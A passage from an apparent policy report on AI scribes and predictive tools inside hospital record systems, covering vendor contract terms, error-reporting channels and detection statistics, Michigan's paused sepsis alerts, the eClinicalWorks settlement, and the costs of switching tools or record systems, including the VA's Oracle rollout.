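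Screenshots are also a poor measure of openness about AI. A screenshot can show that a drug name is cut off, but it can't show whether a sepsis score is wrong. The evidence in the Michigan study was counts of alerts and missed patients. To find out whether the rule has helped independent testing of AI, someone would have to ask researchers whether a contract, a vendor or their own hospital had stopped them from publishing results.

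### Liability when an AI tool is wrong

Hold-harmless clauses matter more for AI than for older software because AI scribes make the learned intermediary argument look stronger. The doctor reads and signs the draft, so the vendor can point out that the doctor approved it. But Meijer and de Jong found that a quick scan of their scribe's drafts was unsafe. If doctors have to read every note slowly, the scribe saves less time, which hospitals largely buy scribes to do.

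A contract can also shift liability by limiting what the product is for. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, reports that Ontario tells healthcare organizations to be cautious if a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts," and points out that health care is usually high risk. A clinic that accepted such a term might find, after a wrong dose in a note harmed a patient, that the vendor had never agreed to the scribe being used for medical notes.

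Ontario also tells organizations to ask about a scribe's training data, testing and validation before they buy it. Saskatchewan's guidance focuses on the contract, including terms that would let the vendor use patients' information for other purposes. It warns that many Canadian scribe contracts follow federal privacy law instead of the province's health privacy law. The study concludes that such checks reduce uncertainty about the product but can't replace the clinician's responsibility for each note. This leaves the clinician responsible even for errors that better software would not have made.

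Small clinics may get better terms if a larger body examines vendors for them. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health organization, ran a competitive selection process and published a list of nine approved scribe vendors, which Manitoba's guidance mentions. An equivalent American organization could refuse to list any company whose contract contained a gag clause or a blanket hold-harmless clause. A startup would find it harder to ignore a list that hundreds of hospitals used than one small hospital's objection to its contract.

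The clinician's signature is a weaker defense for predictive models because nobody can check a sepsis score by reading it, and when the model fails to raise an alert, there may be nothing to read. A fairer contract would make the vendor liable for faults in the model and the hospital liable for choosing a bad threshold or ignoring a correct alert. To apply it, both sides would need the scores and the alert log from the day of the error. Information blocking law may not entitle the hospital to that log, so the contract should guarantee access to it.

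## How errors are reported and who learns of them

A doctor who is free to report a faulty AI tool may still report it to someone who can't act on the report. Most errors are noticed one at a time, in separate hospitals, and a single error rarely shows whether the tool, the record system or the person using them was at fault.

In an invented case, a doctor tells a patient to keep taking fifteen milligrams of prednisone, a steroid, and the AI scribe built into the EHR writes "fifty." The doctor signs the note without noticing. A week later, a second doctor renews the prescription from the note, and a hospital pharmacist sees that the dose has more than tripled. The pharmacist's discovery could travel through four channels:

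| | Who must report | Who may report | Who sees the report | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's incident system | Nobody under federal law, though hospital policy usually expects it | Any employee | The safety office and the managers involved | Staff correct the dose and move on |
| Vendor's support desk | The hospital, if its contract requires it | The hospital | The vendor | Support staff treat it as a one-time mistake |
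| Patient safety organization | Nobody | Hospitals, clinicians and EHR vendors | The organization, which must keep the details confidential | The hospital never forwards it |
| FDA's device database | Manufacturers and, for deaths and serious injuries, hospitals | Anyone | The FDA and, with some details removed, the public | The software isn't a medical device, or nobody connects it to the harm |

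### From the pharmacist to the FDA

The pharmacist can phone the doctor and get the dose corrected without reporting the error. This protects the patient, but the hospital learns nothing about the scribe. Even events that harm patients often go unreported. In 2012 the health department's inspector general found that hospital staff had entered only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients into their incident systems, often because they did not think the event needed reporting. ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates faults in medical technology, ranked the failure to recognize and report harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth.

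When an AI scribe drafts a note, the source of an error is harder to recognize. A pharmacist who sees a wrong dose in a note that a doctor signed will probably report it in the incident system as a "prescribing error" under the doctor's name. Nobody will look at the scribe until someone asks how the dose got into the note.

If the safety office suspects the scribe, the hospital's IT staff can send the vendor a support request. The vendor's staff will want to compare the draft with the recording, but they can't if the recording is already gone. They may then advise the hospital to remind its doctors to read drafts carefully, which is reasonable but doesn't fix the fault. No general federal rule requires the vendor to warn its other customers about a single support request.

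A patient safety organization collects reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. Congress created these organizations in a 2005 law that makes the reports confidential and, with few exceptions, keeps them out of lawsuits. This protection eases hospitals' worry that documenting software errors will help a patient's lawyer. The 21st Century Cures Act extended the protection to EHR vendors in 2016. But because the reports are confidential, other hospitals can't look them up, and they learn of a problem only if the organization publishes a warning.

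The FDA's database is the only one of the four that the public can search. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). They have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection (FDA, *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*). A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Doctors' offices, which also use scribes, have none of these duties.

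All of this applies only to medical devices, and scribes that only draft notes generally aren't devices. So in the prednisone case, no federal law requires the pharmacist, the hospital or the vendor to report anything. Some states require hospitals to report serious harm, but the pharmacist prevented it.

### What pooled reports can show

Suppose the scribe's mistake harms a patient once in every 50,000 uses, and a hospital uses the scribe 20,000 times a year. The hospital can expect 20,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.4 cases a year. For rare events that happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number of cases:

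- no case: e^(−0.4), or about 67%
- exactly one: 0.4 × 67%, or about 27%
- two or more: the remaining 6%

The hospital therefore has about a 33% chance of seeing at least one case in a year, and little reason to suspect anything but bad luck if it does. The chance of noticing a pattern rises quickly as more hospitals combine their cases. The last column assumes staff report 14% of cases, the rate the inspector general found in 2012.

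| Hospitals combined | Expected cases a year | Chance of two or more | Expected reports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 20 | 8 | 99.7% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 20 | almost certain | 2.8 |
| 500 | 200 | almost certain | 28 |

One hospital's safety office would receive a report of this fault about once every 18 years. A vendor with 500 such customers would receive one about every 13 days if every hospital passed its reports on. A vendor with only 50 customers would wait more than four months between reports, so a large market share helps a vendor find rare faults.

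Even 28 reports may not stand out, because dosing errors also have causes other than software. Suppose those other causes produce a similar harm once in 5,000 uses. A hospital would have four such cases a year without the fault and 4.4 with it, a difference too small to detect. Across 500 hospitals, the number would rise from 2,000 to 2,200. Chance alone typically moves a count of 2,000 by about 45 (its square root), so an increase of 200 would be convincing evidence of a fault. But if staff reported only 14% of cases, the count would rise from 280 to 308, and chance could easily explain that increase. Better reporting by staff would therefore help even a vendor with hundreds of customers detect the fault.

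The vendor can also learn of errors without anyone reporting them, because doctors catch many errors while a scribe's note is still a draft, and the software can record each correction. If doctors corrected 50 wrong doses for every one that harmed a patient, the 500 hospitals would produce 10,000 corrections a year. An average hospital would have 20, enough to reveal the fault to someone who looked for it. These corrections would be a hospital's best chance of finding the fault on its own, but it would need access to its unsigned drafts, which information blocking law may not guarantee.

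Whoever holds reports from many customers can detect faults that no single customer can. On a dominant platform, the vendor usually holds them, because it receives support requests from all its customers, and it also knows how often they use the tool. A patient safety organization may receive hundreds of reports without knowing whether they came from 100,000 uses or 10 million.

### One vendor, one fault, one repair

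If the vendor finds the prednisone fault, it can correct the speech software and update it at all 500 hospitals. With 20 smaller vendors, each would have to find its own version of the fault, and some would have too few customers to notice it. This is a strong safety argument for a large platform.

The same arrangement would let one update introduce the fault at all 500 hospitals, leading to about 17 cases a month until the vendor removed it. Releasing the update to a few hospitals first would help with common faults but not much with this one, because a one-month trial at 50 hospitals would produce fewer than two cases on average. If staff reported 14% of cases, there would be about a 79% chance that the vendor received no reports from the trial.

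A repair also doesn't correct notes that doctors have already signed. If the fault lasted a year, the wrong doses would remain in patients' charts, and some would have been copied into other hospitals' records. The hospitals could search for them only if the vendor disclosed what the fault was and when it started. The vendor may lose sales or face lawsuits if it discloses the fault, but a quiet fix protects only future patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs depended on such disclosure when its new record system sent orders to a queue that users did not know existed.

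Patient safety organizations can detect some patterns that a single vendor can't. If Epic's scribe and Microsoft's both confused "fifteen" with "fifty," Epic would see only its own customers' reports, while an organization with reports from both groups might recognize a common cause, such as shared speech technology. ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices run a patient safety organization that has collected more than eight million reports of all kinds, according to ECRI. Its main difficulty is that few people who report a wrong dose will name the software that wrote the dose.

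### How eClinicalWorks' faults came out

In 2017 the EHR vendor eClinicalWorks and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a case about faults in its software. The information came from outside the company, from Brendan Delaney, a software technician who worked for New York City and had helped install the system at the Rikers Island jail. Delaney first warned senior health department officials and city investigators in detail, and said in a statement quoted by MedCity News (2017) that they had responded with "indifference."

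Delaney then sued in 2015 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The government took over the case. Its allegations, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, included several faults that could directly affect patients. The government alleged that, in some situations, the software did not reliably check for dangerous drug interactions or record orders for scans. It also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of what users did, which might have misled anyone investigating an error.

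The government also accused eClinicalWorks of cheating on an independent certification test. Certified software had to be able to find any drug code in a complete database. The company knew which 16 codes the test would use and, according to the government, typed them directly into the program so that it would pass without having that ability.

The company denied wrongdoing, and the settlement was not a finding of liability. Delaney received about $30 million. Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblower lawsuit against eClinicalWorks settles for $155 million* (2017), a statement from Delaney's lawyers, describes the settlement as the first time the government held an EHR vendor accountable for failing federal standards meant to protect patients.

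False Claims Act lawsuits are an unreliable way to find faults. The ordinary reporting route failed when Delaney's warnings got no further than the city government. The lawsuit succeeded because the government had paid doctors to use certified software and could argue that it had been defrauded. An equally dangerous fault that involved no false claim for federal money would not have supported such a case. These lawsuits also begin under seal, so other customers can't learn about the alleged faults from the court file while the government investigates.

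The settlement required more than the usual rules. For five years, eClinicalWorks had to notify customers promptly of safety problems, keep a full list of them on its customer website and explain how to reduce the risk. An outside organization had to review its quality controls and report to the inspector general twice a year. Customers could also have their data moved to another vendor without penalty. These terms would help with the prednisone fault, because each hospital could look up the problem and check its own notes, but they applied only to eClinicalWorks.

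### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

Six years earlier, an expert committee had proposed making some of these duties universal. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health and is now the National Academy of Medicine, published the committee's report, *Health IT and Patient Safety*, in November 2011. The committee could not say how often health software harmed patients, partly because nobody collected reports of such harm in one place.

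The committee recommended that the health department set up a system for reporting deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions linked to the software. Vendors would have to report, while users could report voluntarily, confidentially and without punishment. The committee also wanted Congress to create an independent body to investigate serious cases, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. Users could freely share their experiences, including screenshots. If safety did not improve enough, the FDA would regulate EHRs.

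It makes sense to require vendors to report errors but leave reporting voluntary for users. A nurse who fears punishment will report less, so requiring nurses to report could backfire. A vendor has many more reports and a stronger commercial reason to keep quiet. But a duty to report can also make a vendor less eager to look for errors, since its support staff can avoid creating a reportable case by classifying a complaint as a user's mistake.

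The government adopted the voluntary parts more readily than the mandatory ones. ONC's 2013 safety plan relied mainly on patient safety organizations, accreditation and existing certification rules. That year the vendors' trade association published a code of conduct whose signatories promised to work with patient safety organizations and tell customers about serious safety problems. In 2014 federal agencies proposed a national center for health IT safety. A 2015 plan for the center gave it no power to investigate or regulate, and Congress never funded it.

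Congress did act on free communication in 2016 by restricting gag clauses. The same law removed most record-keeping software from the FDA's authority over devices, which largely ruled out the committee's fallback. The United States still has no independent investigator for health software and no general requirement that EHR vendors report harm from software that isn't a device.

### What the FDA's reports show about AI

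The mandatory system produces few useful reports about AI tools that are devices. Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them.

None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The missing location is a serious problem because an AI tool can work well at one hospital and poorly at another.

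Counting reports can also mislead. Both deaths in the data appeared in reports about the blood sugar app, but each report either stated that the death was unrelated or gave no sign that the app was involved. A heart rate monitoring system had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff. Babic and colleagues warned that the companies with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about filing them.

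*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined the FDA's reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices authorized by August 2024, 826 (91%) appeared in neither source. Of these 826, 22 had been recalled, about half of the 43 recalls in the study, and a search of the public reports would have given no warning about them. The lack of reports could still mean that most of the 826 work well. The search may also have missed some reports because it matched them by product and company name.

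*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found similarly low rates. Of the AI devices cleared by July 2023, 5.2% had reports of harm or malfunction and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower than the rates for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice. Most of the devices in Ren and colleagues' study were also for radiology, so these numbers are weak evidence about predictive models and scribes inside EHRs.

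Some AI faults can't appear in an individual report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, the tool may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. Each of the 70 healthy patients would look like a chance result to the doctor who treated them.

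Epic's first sepsis model had this kind of problem. A nurse could report a patient it missed, but the 2021 Michigan study was needed to show how often that happened. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and they seldom think to report that. Incident reports are therefore better at exposing a scribe that writes the wrong dose than a model that predicts poorly, and they can't replace outside testing of either.

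The FDA has made its reports easier to search. The agency says it launched a single system in March 2026 for all the products it regulates, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May and publish them in real time. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that device reports in the new system would go back to 1986, whereas the old one covered ten years, and that the duties to report have not changed. The faster database will therefore help people find patterns in the reports, but it won't add reports that nobody has to file.

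### Voluntary reporting of AI errors

ECRI is trying to fill part of this gap. It has taken confidential reports about medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it began asking specifically for AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. The service is free and open to any clinician or hospital, and it also covers products that the FDA does not regulate. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a hazard. The pharmacist in the prednisone case could report the error to ECRI without waiting for the hospital to act.

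ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. The uncertainty is striking because people in these roles would normally receive reports of such errors. About 9%, or roughly 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to measure how common such errors are, but it shows that they do happen.

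ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* reports that AI-enabled health technology ranked first that year. The next year, ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that the misuse of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude ranked first. ECRI deliberately tested only general chatbots, not those built for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking is therefore not evidence that chatbots are more dangerous than the AI tools in an EHR. A clinician may also consult a general chatbot without the hospital's knowledge, which makes an error even less likely to enter its incident system.

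ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* ranked being unprepared for a "digital darkness" event, in which a hospital loses its computer systems, as the second hazard. An outage is dangerous, but staff notice it immediately. An AI scribe that gets one dose in thousands wrong can go unnoticed for months, so detecting its errors depends far more on reporting.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI also encouraged voluntary reporting in their 2025 guidance on AI. Hospitals would share AI safety events confidentially, without details that identify the hospital or patient, through independent bodies such as patient safety organizations. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine proposed a similar system for users, but it also proposed mandatory reporting for vendors. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals and has no similar power over the companies that sell them software.

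Public registries of AI failures already exist outside health care. One, the AI Incident Database, collects reports of failures in many industries, mostly from news stories. It can include the details of a lawsuit or a scandal, but a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches will not make the news. ECRI says health care has no central system that tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading output and how often that output reaches patients.

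Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the FDA had hired ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part and had begun to receive AI reports through its own network. Schabacker gave no timetable. Following the same tools across many hospitals could reveal the gradual or statistical failures that individual reports miss. But the contract covers devices, so it may exclude scribes that only draft notes. ECRI will also still need someone to supply the number of times each tool was used, and for a tool built into an EHR, the vendor is most likely to have that number.

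## What it takes to stop using an unsafe tool

If a hospital concludes from tests or error reports that an AI tool is unsafe, it can turn the tool off, replace it with another company's tool or replace the whole EHR. Turning off an alert can be quick and cheap. Replacing an EHR takes years and costs far more than most AI tools are worth, so few hospitals would do it just to get rid of an unsafe tool. A hospital that can't manage without this kind of tool therefore needs an affordable third-party replacement that works with its EHR.

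### The costs of each response

| Response | What the hospital spends or gives up |
|---|---|
| Turn the tool off | The tool's benefits, staff time to return to the old way of working, and any fees it still owes |
| Replace it with a third-party tool | A new licence, a connection to the EHR, training, a local evaluation, and perhaps a period of running both tools |
| Replace the EHR | New software and equipment, the transfer of old records, training for nearly all staff, slower work for months, and new connections and tests for every AI tool |

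A simple rule is to switch when the harm avoided over the rest of the contract exceeds the switching cost, which is everything listed in the right-hand column.

Suppose a hospital has five years left on its EHR contract, which includes an AI scribe at no separate charge. The scribe saves $600,000 worth of doctors' time a year, but its errors cause harm that the hospital values at $400,000 a year. A startup's scribe would save as much time and cause $100,000 of harm a year. It would cost $150,000 a year, plus $400,000 upfront for connection, training and testing. All these figures are invented. The last row assumes that a new EHR would come with a scribe as safe as the startup's.

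| Response | Harm avoided over five years | Switching cost over five years | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the scribe off | $2 million | $3.05 million ($3 million of doctors' time and $50,000 to reorganize work) | No |
| Replace it with the startup's scribe | $1.5 million | $1.15 million | Yes |
| Replace the EHR | $1.5 million | $100 million | No |

Bundling makes the vendor's scribe more expensive to replace. If the hospital paid for the scribe separately, at $100,000 a year, and could stop paying, replacing it would cost $650,000 instead of $1.15 million. But replacement is worthwhile even with the bundle, so bundling alone does not prevent this hospital from switching.

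The hospital cannot replace its scribe if the vendor won't let the startup's scribe write to the chart, or if no startup is left in the market. A high price can have the same effect. If the vendor charged the startup $100,000 a year for its connection and the startup passed this on to the hospital, replacement would cost $1.65 million and no longer be worthwhile, so the hospital would keep a scribe that causes four times as much harm as the alternative.

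Even then, the hospital would turn the scribe off if the harm exceeded $610,000 a year, because the harm would outweigh the value of the time saved. If the startup's scribe were available at the original price, the hospital would switch once the harm exceeded $330,000 a year. Losing the alternative therefore matters most for tools that are useful but moderately dangerous, which may describe many AI scribes.

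The rule is hard to apply because hospitals rarely know how much harm a tool causes. Patients bear much of that harm, and a hospital that counted only the half it expected to pay for would estimate the avoided harm at $750,000 and keep the vendor's scribe. The rule also leaves out any harm after the contract ends. With two years left, replacement would avoid $600,000 of harm and cost $700,000, so the hospital would wait, even if it expected to renew and use the same scribe for another decade.

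A temporary pause is much easier to justify. Turning off the scribe for a month would cost about $50,000 in doctors' time, and the hospital could use the month to find out how bad the problem was.

### Michigan turns off its sepsis alerts

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 filled the University of Michigan's hospital with a new kind of patient, and nurses complained of too many alerts from Epic's sepsis tool. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization.

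*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee governing clinical AI took Epic's sepsis model out of use because of dataset shift. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. Epic had trained its model before the pandemic, when a fever was a better clue to bacterial sepsis. COVID-19 also causes fevers, so the relationship between fever and sepsis that the model had learned no longer held.

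The study of hospitals from Michigan and three other health systems shows how much the alerts increased. The researchers applied a threshold of 6 at all 24 hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
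| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Three weeks into the pandemic, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Some of the increase in alerts may have reflected real illness, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not check how many alerts were right, so their counts don't prove that the model had become less accurate. They point out that even correct alerts might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis.

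Michigan therefore acted before it had fully measured the problem. This was reasonable, because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves, and later tests showed that the model had missed most cases there even before the pandemic. Michigan also had few other choices. Finlayson and colleagues list retraining among the remedies for dataset shift, but customers could not retrain the first version of Epic's model.

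The case shows that a hospital can quickly stop using a native tool without leaving its EHR vendor. Here, that took nurses who complained, a committee that could act on the complaints and a setting that the hospital controlled. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for clinicians to report concerns about AI, and that they tell whoever reports a concern what happened to it.

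Many hospitals probably lack the information or staff to act on an unsafe tool, not the ability to turn it off. The organizations that kept the old sepsis model for years after the Michigan study could presumably have turned off its alerts.

An alert is also one of the easiest tools to give up, because the rest of the work continues without it. If a hospital turns off a scribe, doctors have to write their own notes again, perhaps with less time because the hospital has since shortened appointments. If the scribe also supplies the summary for the next visit and the text for the bill, the hospital has to find another source for those too.

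### Replacing one tool with another

There is little published evidence on the cost of switching between native and third-party AI tools. KLAS asked hospitals in 2025 whether they planned to move to Epic's scribe, but plans don't show how long a switch takes, what it costs or whether it reduces errors.

Even an upgrade from the same vendor can take a lot of work, as it did when Mass General Brigham set up Epic's revised sepsis model. Finlayson and colleagues advise that, before relying on a model in a new setting, hospitals run it without showing clinicians its output. This makes the change safer, but an unsafe tool may remain in use longer unless the hospital turns it off in the meantime.

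The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) buys AI scribes under a separate contract from its electronic health record system. If a scribe proves unsafe, the department can look for another without changing the record system.

Other hospitals could protect themselves in their EHR contracts. They could ask for a separate price for each AI feature, with the right to drop it and stop paying. They could also ask the vendor to give outside tools the same connections its own tools have, at a fixed fee. In the invented example, capping that fee at $70,000 a year would keep the startup's scribe worth buying.

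### Replacing the whole record system

Hospitals change EHRs, but not often. KLAS's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* reports that 60 organizations with 164 hospitals made a purchase decision in 2025. That was 40% fewer hospitals than in 2024, when the decisions covered 272, and about half as many as in 2023.

Even 164 overstates how many hospitals left their vendor, because KLAS includes customers who moved to a newer system from the same company, as most of Meditech's did. If the roughly 4,400 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's survey were all in the market for an EHR, they would each choose one about every 27 years on average at the 2025 rate, or every 16 years at the 2024 rate. An AI tool can become unsafe after a single update, so a hospital can't rely on its next EHR purchase to solve the problem.

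*US Acute Care EHR Market Share 2026* (Tate and Warburton, 2026) attributes the fall in 2025 to uncertainty about government policy, spending on technologies such as AI that promised faster returns, and Oracle Health customers waiting to see what the company would do. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily show that hospitals were trapped, and some of them will probably decide later. But spending on AI tools for an existing EHR may make that EHR harder to leave, because the hospital would have to reconnect and retest the tools in a new system. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a new EHR, or even a routine update, can change the definitions of the data a model uses and cause the model to malfunction.

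The hospitals that did leave had limited options. Both large health systems that chose an organization-wide EHR in 2025 picked Epic. A small hospital can also join a larger neighbor's Epic system through the Community Connect program. Seven standalone hospitals with fewer than 200 beds chose this option in 2025, according to TechTarget. Joining saves a small hospital much of the work, but the hospital may then depend on both its neighbor and Epic to turn off an unsafe tool.

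### Taking the records along

A hospital can't leave its EHR unless it can take its patients' records with it. For this purpose, ONC's *§170.315(b)(10) Electronic Health Information export* requires federally certified software to be able to export either one patient's records or all patients' records. The files must be in a computer-readable format and include a link to a public description of that format.

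The rule lets each vendor choose its own format, so the new vendor has to work out how the old one stored, say, a medication that a doctor stopped and restarted. The public description of the format makes this possible, but someone still has to translate the data and check the result, because a mistake could leave a drug allergy out of the new record.

The export covers only electronic health information, so it probably leaves out alert logs, unused scribe drafts and the model's formula, all of which a hospital might need to investigate an AI tool. It may also leave out the hospital's own settings, such as alert thresholds.

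Exports may also omit information from an AI feature that the vendor added after certification, because ONC's *Electronic Health Information export* (2025) requires export only of information that the product could store when it was certified. The requirement does cover the whole product, not just its certified part, as ONC's *(b)(10) EHI Export Factsheet* (2023) explains.

A hospital that leaves its vendor because of an unsafe tool should copy the tool's scores and alert logs while it still has access to them. Otherwise it may be unable to find the patients the tool harmed or show another hospital what went wrong. ONC's *Getting Ready for EHI Export* warns that the export function has limits, and notes that the rule requires vendors to provide it but does not require hospitals to use it.

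HTI-5, the rule that repeals the model card requirement, appears to have left the export function unchanged. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* does not list it among the criteria to be removed or revised, and the final rule's table of contents has no section on it. According to Pennic, ONC kept 39 criteria intact. The final rule does amend the condition that requires vendors to offer the export, but the amendment Pennic describes removes a different duty, to keep risk management for predictive tools up to date.

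ONC had also proposed dropping the criteria that require certified software to record users' actions and produce audit reports. Pennic reports that ONC kept the basic privacy and security requirements, which presumably include these criteria. The logs would help an investigator find out who opened a chart or changed an order, even though the export omits them.

### Patient harm at the Department of Veterans Affairs

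The VA's experience with Oracle Health is a well-documented example of how hard it can be for a hospital system to stop replacing its EHR once it has started. The faults were in the EHR, not in an AI tool, but a hospital whose AI is inseparable from its EHR could face the same choices.

VA had used its own record system, VistA, for more than 30 years and had abandoned three attempts to modernize it. In May 2018 it signed a contract worth up to $10 billion with Cerner, which Oracle later bought. It chose Cerner partly because the military was installing the same system. In October 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to switch.

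Four days later, someone at the hospital reported that orders were going missing. When a doctor ordered a scan or an appointment, the software offered a list of locations, some of which did not match the type of order. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order without a warning and sent it to a holding area called the "unknown queue", which staff did not know existed. VistA would have rejected such an order and alerted the doctor.

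*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA OIG, 2022), a report by the department's inspector general, found that more than 11,000 orders had gone astray by June 2021. Investigators found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about the queue beforehand. Yet the queue was an option in every version of Cerner's record system, and users had mentioned it on a company help forum as early as 2014.

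VA's clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments of possible harm and identified 149 cases:

| Severity | Cases | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | Permanent loss of function, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury and no extra care |

In one of the major cases, a doctor ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue, so nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient was later in immediate danger, called a crisis line, and had to be hospitalized.

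The repairs were slow. Cerner removed the mismatched locations in September 2021, 11 months after the first report, and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. VA staff could not produce their own list of the stranded orders until March 2022. At a meeting that June, a VA official said the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspector general's staff checked it that morning and found 522.

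VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, saying that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled and that VA and Cerner had developed the queue together. The inspector general replied that the evidence did not support this, because the software itself had accepted orders it could not deliver.

VA could not solve the problem by turning the feature off. Leaders at the hospitals using the system strongly opposed removing the queue, presumably because it at least collected the lost orders in one place. VA OIG called keeping or removing the queue a false choice, since better software could have reduced the risk. But no other company could supply a replacement for a part so deep inside Cerner's system, so VA could either press Cerner for repairs or give up the EHR.

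Senior VA leaders learned of the harm in late 2021, but the department installed the system at four more sites between March and June 2022. VA paused the rollout in April 2023, when veterans and clinicians were still reporting that the system fell short. The five sites already using the system kept it during the pause while VA and Oracle worked on improvements. A sixth site, run jointly with the military in North Chicago, adopted it in March 2024.

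VA could wait because almost all its other hospitals still had VistA. A hospital that has shut down its old system can't pause this way.

The bill had grown by then. Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony to Congress from a GAO director, breaks down what VA had committed to the program by early 2025:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The contract for the EHR | 5.85 |
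| Computers, networks and other infrastructure | 3.35 |
| Work by VA's health care arm | 2.85 |
| Program management | 1.48 |
| VA's technology office | 0.32 |
| Total | about 13.84 |

The EHR contract accounted for only 42% of the total. If a hospital's spending follows a similar pattern, the vendor's price is less than half of the cost of switching. An independent estimate from 2022 put the cost of VA's full program at $49.8 billion, including $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation, or roughly $190 million for each of about 170 sites. That per-site figure is a poor guide for an ordinary hospital because VA is unusually large and its project unusually troubled. The military began installing the same system in 2017 and finished in March 2024, so even a very large replacement can be completed.

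VA announced in December 2024 that it would resume the rollout. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published on November 18, 2026, reports that 13 sites started using the system within six months in 2026. VA plans to add 26 more in 2027 and finish by 2031. Officials say the first four of the new sites, all in Michigan, are generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users is not complete. VA had not fully carried out 11 of GAO's 18 recommendations.

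The long installation has also extended VA's dependence on its vendor, Oracle. According to MeriTalk, the contract could run only until May 2028, even with every optional extension. *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031* (Graham, 2026) reported in August 2026 that VA wanted to extend the contract until all its medical centers had switched to the Oracle system. That month, VA raised the contract's ceiling from $10 billion to $27 billion.

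Many members of Congress had not known about the increase. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) describes a unanimous decision to subpoena Oracle. An Oracle executive had told senators in 2022 that the company would absorb the cost of performance problems beyond the original $10 billion. VA estimated the total cost at about $48 billion in September. *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the estimate was $56.5 billion by November and that auditors were still waiting for the records they needed to check it.

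Some VA clinicians want the department to pause the rollout again. An association of VA physicians and dentists asked for independent safety reviews and repairs at the existing sites before any more sites adopt the system, Graham reported in November (*VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*, 2026).

Under the decision rule, the billions already spent should not count, because VA can't recover them. The comparison is between the future costs and harms of continuing and those of the alternatives, which include keeping an aging system that is expensive to maintain and exchanges records poorly. Outsiders can't make that comparison without a cost estimate that auditors can verify or the results of an independent safety review.

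### Whether reputation keeps vendors careful

A vendor could reply that it still has reasons to be careful when contracts are long. It wants customers to renew, and it has to win new ones, who will ask existing customers about their experience. A dangerous AI tool could damage sales of the whole EHR, which is worth far more to the vendor than the tool.

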